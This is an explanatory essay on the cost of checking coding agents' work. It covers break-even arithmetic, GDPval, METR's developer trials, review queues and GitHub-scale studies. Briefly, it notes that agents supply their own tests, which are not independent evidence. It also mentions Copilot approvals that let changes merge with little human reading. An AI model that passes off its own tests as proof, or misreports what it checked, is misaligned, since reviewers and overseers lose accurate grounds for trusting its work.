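# Who pays for verifying the work of AI agents, and whether review costs erase the gains

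## What it costs to check an agent's work, and when the cost cancels the gain

A coding agent is an AI system that does a programming task over many steps with little supervision. It reads and edits a project's files, runs tests, makes further edits, and submits the finished change with a written account of the work. These agents came onto the market in the first half of 2025 and spread quickly. At the start of December 2026, Amplifying (2026), which runs a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on the hosting site GitHub and found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of them. The real share is probably higher, because an agent can work without leaving a mark.

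Somebody then has to check whether the change is right. The time and money this takes, whoever spends them, are the work's verification cost. If that cost is high enough, it cancels the time the agent saved, and some of it falls on people who saved no time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a general, theoretical reason to expect this problem. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verifying the result. People can therefore produce a growing amount of work that they are less and less able to check. In practice, the gap between the two costs depends on who does what in an ordinary software team.

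### One change, from request to release

A developer might have to fix a web shop that wrongly accepts expired discount codes. Working by hand, she writes the fix, runs the tests and opens a pull request. In peer review, a colleague reads the proposed change, may ask for corrections, and approves it. Someone then merges the change into the shared code, and the company eventually releases a new version of the shop. A fault that nobody caught before the release is called an escaped defect. If it takes the shop offline or loses orders, it is an incident, and engineers interrupt their other work to repair it.

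Coding agents shift a developer's work from writing code to briefing the agent and checking its output. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a workflow in which the developer delegates a task to Copilot, which opens a pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review. She then comments to ask for corrections or edits the code herself.

People also approve later steps in the process, though some of these approvals are now optional. GitHub treats Copilot like an unknown contributor to an open-source project. The project's automated workflows, including its tests, don't run until a person presses a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says approval is required because these workflows may have access to passwords and permissions. Waiting for approval also delays test results, so since March 2026 administrators have been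 able to skip this step.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it before the merge. Two people therefore read code that neither of them wrote. When a person wrote the code and a colleague reviewed it, one of the two already knew why each line was there.

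Copilot can also review code, usually returning comments in under 30 seconds. By default, GitHub does not count those comments as approval, but *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announced a setting, still in public preview, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. A team that turns it on could merge a change with very little human reading.

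Even a perfect coding agent would leave much of the work of software development unchanged. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the software life cycle, with the rest going to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If that share is 30% and an agent reduces it to nothing, total effort falls by 30%, or by less if the other work grows.

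### The separate costs and their payers

The dispute is over whether the other 70% grows. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, calls the added part the oversight burden, meaning the cumulative effort to review, validate, repair and integrate what an AI tool produces. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, lists the costs in more detail, from the model and its computing environment through automated tests, review and security checks to rework and incidents. Six cost items are enough for deciding who pays.

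| Cost | What it consists of | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Writing down the task, its context and its limits | The developer |
| Checking the attempt | Reading, running and testing it before anyone else looks | The developer |
| Peer review | Reading, commenting, approving | A colleague or an open-source maintainer |
| Rework | Correcting work that the agent or developer delivered as finished | The developer, or whoever looks after the code later |
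| Escaped defects | Faults in running software, including incidents | Customers and the engineers on call |
| Failed attempts | Tokens and computing that produced nothing usable | The developer under pay-per-use prices, the vendor under a flat fee |

The payers fall into three groups. The vendor sells the agent or the model behind it. The developer uses the agent. "Developer" here includes her employer, who normally pays for her hours and tools, unless the two have different interests. Downstream users rely on the work but didn't ask the agent for it. They include customers, the colleague who reviews the change, and the maintainer (the person who decides which changes an open-source project accepts).

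The work of checking an agent's code is easy to underestimate because the agent usually supplies tests with it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that passing these tests proves little, since tests written by the same agent aren't independent evidence. The developer has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what she wanted, so the labor moves to checking but doesn't shrink. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that agents' patches on a standard benchmark were consistently longer than the reference solutions, so there is more to review.

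Peer review already took time before agents wrote much code. Bhati cites research at Google in which an average change took its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. Only the minutes that an agent adds to or removes from that baseline should be attributed to the agent.

Failed attempts cost money as well as time, because vendors commonly charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Customers charged this way also cannot know the bill beforehand. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, ran eight models, four times each, on 500 real software issues. Runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, although a factor of about two was more typical. The models' forecasts of their own token use were systematically too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual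 use (0.39 at best).

Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. All eight models failed on the same 100 of the 500 tasks, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens, and Kimi-K2 about two million. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. Newer models have replaced these, but *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the same pattern on a single software task, where the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510.

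An accurate measure of what a correct solution requires should include the failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures this in money, as the expected cost of getting one correct solution. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) measures it in tokens, dividing the total output of all runs, including failed ones, by the number of runs that solved the problem. The model Gemma used 45,390 tokens per successful run in the programming language OCaml, 1.4 to 1.9 times as many as in the other three languages.

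People's time still costs more than all this in most settings. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compares the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their output. It describes the engineers' time as the larger cost, which token counts miss. Token counts are also a poor measure of work done. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, their commits (saved changes to the code) were only about 10% higher.

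Bhati proposes a ratio, the Verification Tax, which divides the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the code. The ratio can help reveal a problem, but it is a poor measure of loss. If the price of tokens halves, the ratio doubles even though the amount of checking hasn't changed. A team that approves everything without checking it will also look good by this measure, as Bhati points out. Finding the point where delegation is no longer worthwhile requires comparing it with doing the work by hand.

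### The break-even sum

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. Briefing the agent takes b minutes and checking its attempt takes r. With probability p the attempt is usable. Otherwise the developer throws it away and does the task herself. She always pays b and r, and with probability 1 − p she also pays H, so her expected time is

b + r + (1 − p)H.

Delegating beats working by hand when this is less than H, which simplifies to

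pH > b + r.

On the left is the handwork that she can expect to avoid, and on the right is what she spends to avoid it.

Suppose the discount-code fix takes 120 minutes by hand, and that using the agent takes 10 minutes for the briefing and 30 for the check, with a 70% chance of a usable attempt. The expected time with the agent is 10 + 30 + 0.3 × 120 = 76 minutes, a saving of 44. The saving disappears if the agent's success rate falls to one in three, because a third of 120 is the 40 minutes spent on briefing and checking. It also disappears if the success rate stays at 70% and the check grows from 30 minutes to 74.

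With p = 1, the developer saves 80 minutes and spends the remaining 40 on briefing (b) and checking (r). Any further savings have to come from reducing b or r, which is one reason a truthful report from the agent on what it did and did not test would be worth money.

Defects that review misses can also cancel the time saved. If delegating a task rather than doing it by hand adds a 2% chance of an incident that takes 40 hours of work to repair, the added repair time averages 48 minutes per task (2% of 2,400), which turns the 44-minute saving into a 4-minute loss. Even a careful reviewer can miss bad work in 2% of tasks. If 30% of attempts are bad and the developer catches fourteen out of every fifteen, 2% of delegated tasks still ship with a bad attempt. Most of those will not cause a 40-hour incident, and code written by hand causes incidents too. But a rare incident of this size can outweigh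 everything else in the calculation, and a developer who times her own tasks for a month will probably never see one.

The blog post *The Futzing Fraction* (2025) covers the case where she tries the agent again after a failure instead of doing the work by hand. It adds up the time to write a prompt, wait for the answer and check it, plus the fee converted into time, and divides the total by P × H, the chance of success times the time by hand. If the result is above 1, the tool takes more time than it saves. This is the same threshold as pH > b + r, but the amount of time saved or lost differs. In the discount-code example, retrying until the agent succeeds takes 40 / 0.7, or about 57 minutes, and saves about 63.

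The post's own example, deliberately generous to the AI, is a 45-minute task where each attempt takes five minutes to prompt, one to wait and five to check. The fraction is 0.49 if one attempt in two succeeds, 0.98 at one in four and 1.22 at one in five. More interestingly, the post argues that people will guess these inputs wrong. They remember the one prompt that saved four hours and forget the many ten-minute failures before it, much as gamblers remember a jackpot, so they underestimate checking time and overestimate the success rate.

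Some of the assumptions behind these calculations are shaky. The retry version assumes that attempts are independent, but every model in Bai and colleagues' experiment failed on the same 100 tasks, which suggests that some tasks will fail however often they are retried. Both versions give a rejected attempt no value, although a developer can often salvage half of it. They also assume that the check is perfect (unless one adds a term for incidents), that every minute costs the same, and that p is known. And the calculation applies only to tasks that somebody would have done anyway. If agents lead a team to take on work it would otherwise have skipped, there is no H to save, and the question is whether the result is worth b + r.

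### The same sum in OpenAI's GDPval

An early use of such a sum on measured data comes from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, had AI models attempt them, and asked other experts to compare the results blind with a professional's own work. For 220 of the tasks they also estimated time and money saved. Their formula for "try once, then fix it" is

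M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time, R the time an expert takes to review the result, H the time the task takes by hand, and w the model's win rate. It is the break-even sum with M in place of the briefing.

Professionals reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do a task (H), and monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes to review the model's output (R). Not counting review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person. With review and repair included, and a win rate of 39%, it was 1.12 times as fast. Nearly all of that drop comes from people's time, since the model needed less than five minutes. The paper's figures imply that running the model cost well under a dollar and the review cost $86.

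With these averages, the threshold is a win rate of about 28%. OpenAI's o4-mini was just above it at 29.1%, with a ratio of 1.02. The older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, had a ratio of 0.87, which is slower than using no AI. Repeated attempts increased both the gains and the losses, raising GPT-5's ratio to 1.39 and lowering GPT-4o's to 0.46.

The form of the sum is sound, but it leaves out the time spent briefing the agent. The tasks came with full instructions that somebody had already written. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, so the time spent on briefing should be counted, along with the higher chance of success it brings.

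The other problem is that w is not the same as p. It measures how often graders preferred the model's work to the professional's, and work that is second best can still be usable. When further experts looked at GPT-5's losing entries, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If 29% of all the work GPT-5 did not win with was unusable, around 82% of its total work would have been usable, and the ratio would rise from 1.12 to a little over 2. That is a rough upper figure, because subpar work often needs repair. The paper also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the gain. It counts no time for reviewing the professional's work, though most offices would review that too, and including that time would increase the gain.

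Models have improved since. In *Management as AI superpower*, an essay on when to delegate to AI, Ethan Mollick redoes the calculation for GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time, and gets three hours saved on a seven-hour task. GDPval's measured 109 minutes of review do give about three hours. (The single hour of review that the essay mentions would give about four, less the time to write the prompt.) Part of the jump from 39% to 72% comes from counting ties as successes, which is arguably the better way to estimate p. The ratio of 1.12 is therefore out of date, but the exercise still shows that a 90-fold advantage in speed is almost no guide to the time a person saves.

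Long tasks may be harder to break even on, even though pH grows with H. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily beyond that, and longer work presumably also takes longer to review. Extrapolating from the discount-code fix to a month-long project would therefore be a mistake.

### Gains for one person, costs for another

So far the calculation has counted only the developer's time. Suppose her colleague needs 15 minutes longer to review an agent-written change than a handwritten one. Only the usable 70% of attempts reach him as agent-written changes, so he loses an average of 10.5 minutes per delegated task. She still saves 44 minutes, so the team saves 33.5. If each review took him 90 minutes longer instead, she would still save 44 minutes, but the team would lose time on average for each task she delegates. The team breaks even at about 63 extra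 minutes of review per accepted change.

She can also save more of her own time by forwarding the agent's attempt without reading it. Her expected time then drops to 46 minutes and her saving rises to 74. Her colleague now does the 30 minutes of checking, on bad attempts as well as good ones, and probably takes longer because he knows less about what she wanted. In *Who Pays the Review Cost*, Rahman, Alam and Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. They call the work he inherits "reviewability debt", which reviewers absorb when generated code arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner.

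With the earlier incident included, the developer saves 44 minutes per task, her colleague loses 10.5, and the engineers who repair incidents lose 48. Together they lose 14.5 minutes per task, but the developer alone decides whether to delegate, and she saves time by doing so.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict formally. A worker chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. Checking catches only some errors, and each further unit of effort catches fewer than the last. The worker and her institution weigh success, failure and effort differently; the institution typically has more to lose from a failure and is less concerned about her effort.

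With the paper's illustrative values, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If a task takes her 4 units of effort by hand, handing it over unchecked makes her 2.6 units better off, because the effort she saves outweighs the extra failures. The institution ends up 1.4 units worse off. If she is poor at spotting the AI's errors, not checking is her best choice, so it can be explained without laziness or misplaced trust.

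In the model, a worker's gain is proportional to how much she delegates, so her best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI can therefore move her from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it without a check. Huang and colleagues conclude that failures of accountability can appear abruptly. Real workers mix their tasks more than this, but the mechanism gives a manager reason not to expect a gradual warning.

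### Why waiting grows faster than volume

Review takes up the reviewer's time, and changes also have to wait in a queue to be reviewed. The wait can grow much faster than the number of changes.

In the simplest queue, one reviewer can handle 10 changes a day. If changes arrive at an average rate of 8 a day, the average time from arrival to finished review is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a day. If agents raise the rate to 9.6 a day, it is 1 / (10 − 9.6), or two and a half days. A 20% increase in volume therefore makes the delay five times as long, and the average number of changes waiting or under review rises from 4 to about 24. This happens because work arrives in clumps. A reviewer with room for two extra changes a day can clear a clump by the next day, but one with room for less than half a change is still working through it when the next clump arrives. If 10 or more changes arrive a day, the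 backlog keeps growing and the delay has no stable average.

Slower reviews lengthen delays just as more changes do. If 8 changes arrive a day and each review takes a fifth longer, capacity falls to 8.3 reviews a day and the average delay rises from half a day to three days.

These figures assume that changes arrive at random and independently, that review times vary widely around their average (following an exponential distribution), that the reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, and that the rates hold steady for long enough. If every review took exactly the same time, the delay would rise from 0.3 days to 1.3, a smaller but still more than fourfold increase. Teams also react to a growing queue by adding reviewers, putting urgent changes first, or reading faster and less carefully. Faster reading shortens the queue but lets more defects through. Even so, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans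 Can Review* (2026) found at one company that the queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed after the volume of pull requests outgrew review capacity.

Nobody counts the delay in review against the agent. The developer whose agent adds 1.6 changes a day can start on something else while she waits. But everyone else's 8 changes a day, including those people wrote by hand, wait in the same review queue, and each now takes two days longer.

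## Controlled experiments on developers working with AI

An experiment can time whole tasks done with and without AI. The difference already includes the time spent on briefing, checking and failed attempts, so nobody has to estimate each of these separately to work out the break-even point.

Developers turn to AI when they expect it to help, so comparing how long tasks take with and without it mixes the effect of the tool with the choice of task. Randomly assigning which tasks or which people get AI removes that choice. Hard and easy tasks then split roughly evenly between the groups, and any difference in times comes from either AI or chance. A confidence interval shows the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well.

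A controlled trial usually times only the person doing the task. It leaves out the minutes a colleague spends reading the change, the trouble the next developer has with the code, and the repair work after an incident. In the discount-code example, even a flawless trial of the developer's working time would have measured the time she saved but missed the larger total time lost by her colleague and the engineers on call.

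### Early trials on set tasks

The first trials gave everyone the same small exercise. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In the best known, from 2023, GitHub researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript. Half of them used GitHub's Copilot, which at that time only suggested code as people typed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives the times as 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 56%. At ANZ Bank, Copilot users finished short Python exercises 42% faster. Google tested its own AI tools on 96 of its developers and found that they worked 21% faster, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for proficiency and familiarity with the task.

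Checking took very little effort in the web-server exercise, because the programmers could see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. Code for real projects has to do more than pass tests. A March 2026 item in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests of a standard benchmark. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, also ran the best-known trial on real projects.

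### METR's trial in developers' own projects

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task.

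When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. They recorded their screens and logged their own working time, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

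Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + βA + δ log F.

T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for differences in difficulty, since the AI tasks were by chance slightly harder. The raw averages differed by 34%, and the regression reduced that difference to 19%.

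Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. METR (2026) later gave the confidence interval as +2% to +39%, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own logs, so inaccurate timekeeping doesn't seem to explain the result.

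### How much of the slowdown was checking

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, all of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Yet in the 44 recordings of AI-allowed work that Becker and colleagues labeled by activity, developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it.

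Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI allowed. Of those 119 minutes, about 11 (9%) go to reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 5 (4%) go to waiting. Without the reviewing and cleanup, the task would still take about 108 minutes, and without the waiting as well, about 103. Reviewing and cleanup account for much of the slowdown, but eliminating them would not make working with AI faster than working by hand.

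The 9% probably understates the time spent checking AI work, because testing and debugging had a separate label that covered both AI-written and human-written code. The developers also spent time writing prompts, some of it on attempts they later discarded. One of them lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and doing it by hand. Robbes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 21 programmers using Copilot spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code.

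The share of accepted suggestions can't stand in for p, the chance that an attempt at a task is usable, because one task involves many suggestions. But the break-even condition, pH > b + r, helps explain why these developers lost time. They knew their projects well, so H was small. Much of what they knew was undocumented, such as why one line of code was needed to handle an odd case of backward compatibility. Including that knowledge in a prompt raises b, while omitting it lowers p. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence for this account: the slowdown was larger on tasks where the developer had more experience with that kind of work. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any single cause, and expected AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

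When AI was allowed, developers in the trial spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after a colleague reviewed their change, compared with 9 minutes when it wasn't. The difference could easily be due to chance. The results don't include the time reviewers spent.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken 80. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

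The developers' mistaken belief that AI had made them faster matters because they were free not to use it on any task. People should stop using a tool that slows them down, but only if they notice that it does. They may also have had reasons other than speed for using AI. Some said that working with it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Accepting slower work in return for less effort would be sensible, but it doesn't explain why they thought they had been faster.

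The developers were wrong about how much time AI would save overall, but they could tell which tasks it would do comparatively well on. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, a third or more.

Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them have this problem too. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR was skeptical that the effect was so large. The survey also covered value, not speed, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the trial's.

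### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

The tools of early 2025 are now out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial that began in August 2025, when developers were moving to more autonomous agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

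| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time, so METR's phrase "speedup of -18%" is easy to read backward. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns about posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity boost. Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, or even slowed the work modestly, in either group.

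METR thinks the real savings were probably larger than these estimates. More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours by hand but that he thought AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working by hand even less attractive.

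A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take by hand. She submits 60 hours of it, on which AI saves 4%, and holds back 40 hours, on which AI would halve the time. The trial would report a saving of 4%, but using AI on all her work would save about 22%.

If developers hold back the tasks where they expect the most from AI, METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, because developers in the first trial were fairly good at picking out the tasks where AI did relatively well. The size of the bias can't be determined from the trial. Reluctance to work without AI may prove little by itself, since the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

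Agents also made task time hard to measure. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken them. Timing the whole session counts the agent's working time as the developer's, but pausing the timer whenever she switches away leaves out the time she needs to get back into the task. Some also said they produced different amounts of tests and documentation with AI than without, in which case the two groups of tasks weren't quite the same work.

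METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this partly on conversations with participants, and called the trial's data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Measuring without a no-AI group

If people won't work without AI, researchers need another baseline. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tried to estimate one from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. She used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

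Deng treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain. People use Claude Code on tasks that suit it and on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In one small sample, such skipped tasks made up about 47% of the estimated manual work. The AI judge also tended to estimate longer times than people did. When several staff members estimated their own savings, each estimate was below the factor calculated for that person. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, developers perceived a larger gain than the one calculated, but neither of Deng's numbers came from timing the work with and without AI.

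For measuring verification time, the method's more serious weakness is that it counts human time by adding up ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message to the agent. Someone who reads a long change for half an hour without typing may add nothing to the total, and a colleague who reviews it elsewhere also adds nothing. The method can also overcount, because a single short message counts as ten minutes. The person with the highest factor ran the most agents at once, with an average of at least 2.3 main agents active, and unread output can pile up when someone runs several agents at once.

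METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) again assigns participants at random, but everyone gets AI, either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

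The design solves two problems of the follow-up trial, because participants can't hold back tasks and don't have to give up AI. But it can't show what either model adds to a person working alone. The ratio could be 1.8 whether Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed or halved it. If it halved their speed, people with Fable 5 would still have been slightly slower than people with no AI. That is implausible for a task like this one, but ruling it out takes evidence from elsewhere. Success was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a script, so the result may not carry over to work where checking takes most of the effort.

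### The next developer's time

None of these trials followed the code after the task ended. Borg and colleagues did, in an experiment that tested whether later developers need more time to work on AI-assisted code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new developers each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, all without AI. Most participants in both phases were professionals.

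The 75 later developers who finished showed no sign of a penalty from inheriting AI-assisted code. Those who inherited it took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited handwritten code. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so a considerable benefit and a noticeable penalty are both still possible. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code.

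This is good evidence against a large, general maintenance penalty, at least for the tools of late 2024, most of which were assistants that completed code or answered questions. It is weaker evidence about agents that write whole features. The study design also has two weaknesses. Whether developers in the first phase used AI depended on their habits and preferences, not on random assignment. And only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, the completion times would not reflect their difficulties.

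Developers in the experiment also inherited only a modest amount of code. Four of the 39 developers who used AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working without it added more than 660. Much of the largest submission consisted of comments, tests and a styling library, so length alone doesn't make code hard to change. But if a project grows this way with every feature, its maintainers have more to read, and one follow-up task of two or three hours can't measure that effect. Evidence on defects in merged code has to come from longer records of real projects.

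The next developer to work on the code may also be the same person a week later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for playing a variant of tic-tac-toe. The study compared an agent that edited the students' code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

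Next, all the students extended their websites with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had started from more complete websites. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the students who had used the agent did worse. The adjusted result is weaker evidence than the rest, because the agent had affected the quality of the first website, so comparing students with equal first scores undoes part of the random assignment. The loss of understanding doesn't depend on that adjustment.

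It matters for peer review because a reviewer who finds something odd normally asks the author, and in this experiment the quality of the agent users' code no longer indicated who understood it. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming wrote better first versions. Nearly all the agent users produced good first versions, but their comprehension still depended on what they knew. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, but a better model would not obviously help, since code that works the first time gives its author even less reason to read it.

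### Timing the review itself

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels so that different people saw the same passage with and without one. People had written all of the code before tools like ChatGPT existed, and the researchers had planted some faults in it. Any difference between reviews of labeled and unlabeled passages therefore came from what the reviewers believed about the code.

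Reviewers spent longer looking at labeled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. They did not seem to read more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between stops, a common measure of skimming. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to both kinds of code. Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many of the planted faults reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped them find more.

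The extra time is small next to the margin in the discount-code example, where the team broke even at about 63 additional minutes of review per accepted change. A 60% increase would add that much only if the handwritten version took 105 minutes to review. But the experiment measured only the time added by suspicion, on files of about 77 lines, with a ten-minute limit on each and no dependence on the rest of a project. Real agent-written changes can also be longer than handwritten ones, and their author may be unable to explain them. Both would add to review time, and the experiment held both fixed.

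## Studies across many firms and developers, from code written to software released

A controlled trial measures the time until a developer finishes her task. Whether the time she saves leads to more finished software depends on review, release and use, which take months and involve other people. Two large studies from 2026 cover this longer period, one using records of individual developers on GitHub and the other using records of whole firms. In both, the amount of code grew much more than the amount of finished software.

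Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of work that shows up in finished output. If agents raise the amount of code by 40% and finished work by 10%, the pass-through is a quarter.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

The developers and firms in these studies chose when to start using agents. Comparing each one only before and after adoption would mix the effect of agents with the effects of other changes, such as a growing team. Difference-in-differences instead compares the change among adopters with the change among those who adopted later or not at all.

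Suppose a firm gives its engineers agents in March, and its monthly output rises from 100 to 120 finished tasks by September. A similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 110 over the same months. The second firm shows roughly what would have happened at the first without agents, so the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 10 tasks a month. When firms adopt at different dates, the late adopters can serve as the comparison for the early ones. A matched event study applies the same idea to individuals by pairing each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt and tracking the gap between them from the weeks before adoption to the weeks after.

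Both methods assume that without the tool the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the gap between the groups was steady before adoption, but they cannot observe what the adopters would have done afterward without the tool.

The assumption fails if fast-growing firms adopt first, because the tool then looks better than it is. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found this pattern among 5,414 multinational firms. Those that bought GitHub Copilot early had been hiring more people before it went on sale to businesses. To avoid this problem, they used the dates on which firms review their existing contracts with GitHub. Those schedules predate Copilot, and a review made it easier to buy. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Since the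 schedule presumably had nothing to do with growth, this comparison is closer to random assignment.

Hidden AI use biases the estimate the other way, toward zero, because the comparison firm gains too if its engineers use AI without leaving a trace. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changes when a firm adopts agents, such as a stricter rule on approvals.

### From commits to releases on GitHub

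In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use for more than 100,000 developers. They estimated the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code while a person types; agents that a developer supervises as they work; and agents that work alone and then submit a pull request.

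The researchers matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have used AI without the researchers knowing. The match also had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding day, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. The table shows the change in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the initial experimenting had passed.

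| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues add up the tools' effects because developers adopt newer tools alongside older ones. The totals are about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program). Agents working alone could not publish releases, so the study counts their contribution to releases as zero.

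The gain in releases was about a sixth of the gain in commits and only about 2% of the gain in lines of code. Lines of code are a poor basis for comparison, though, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job, as Demirer and colleagues note.

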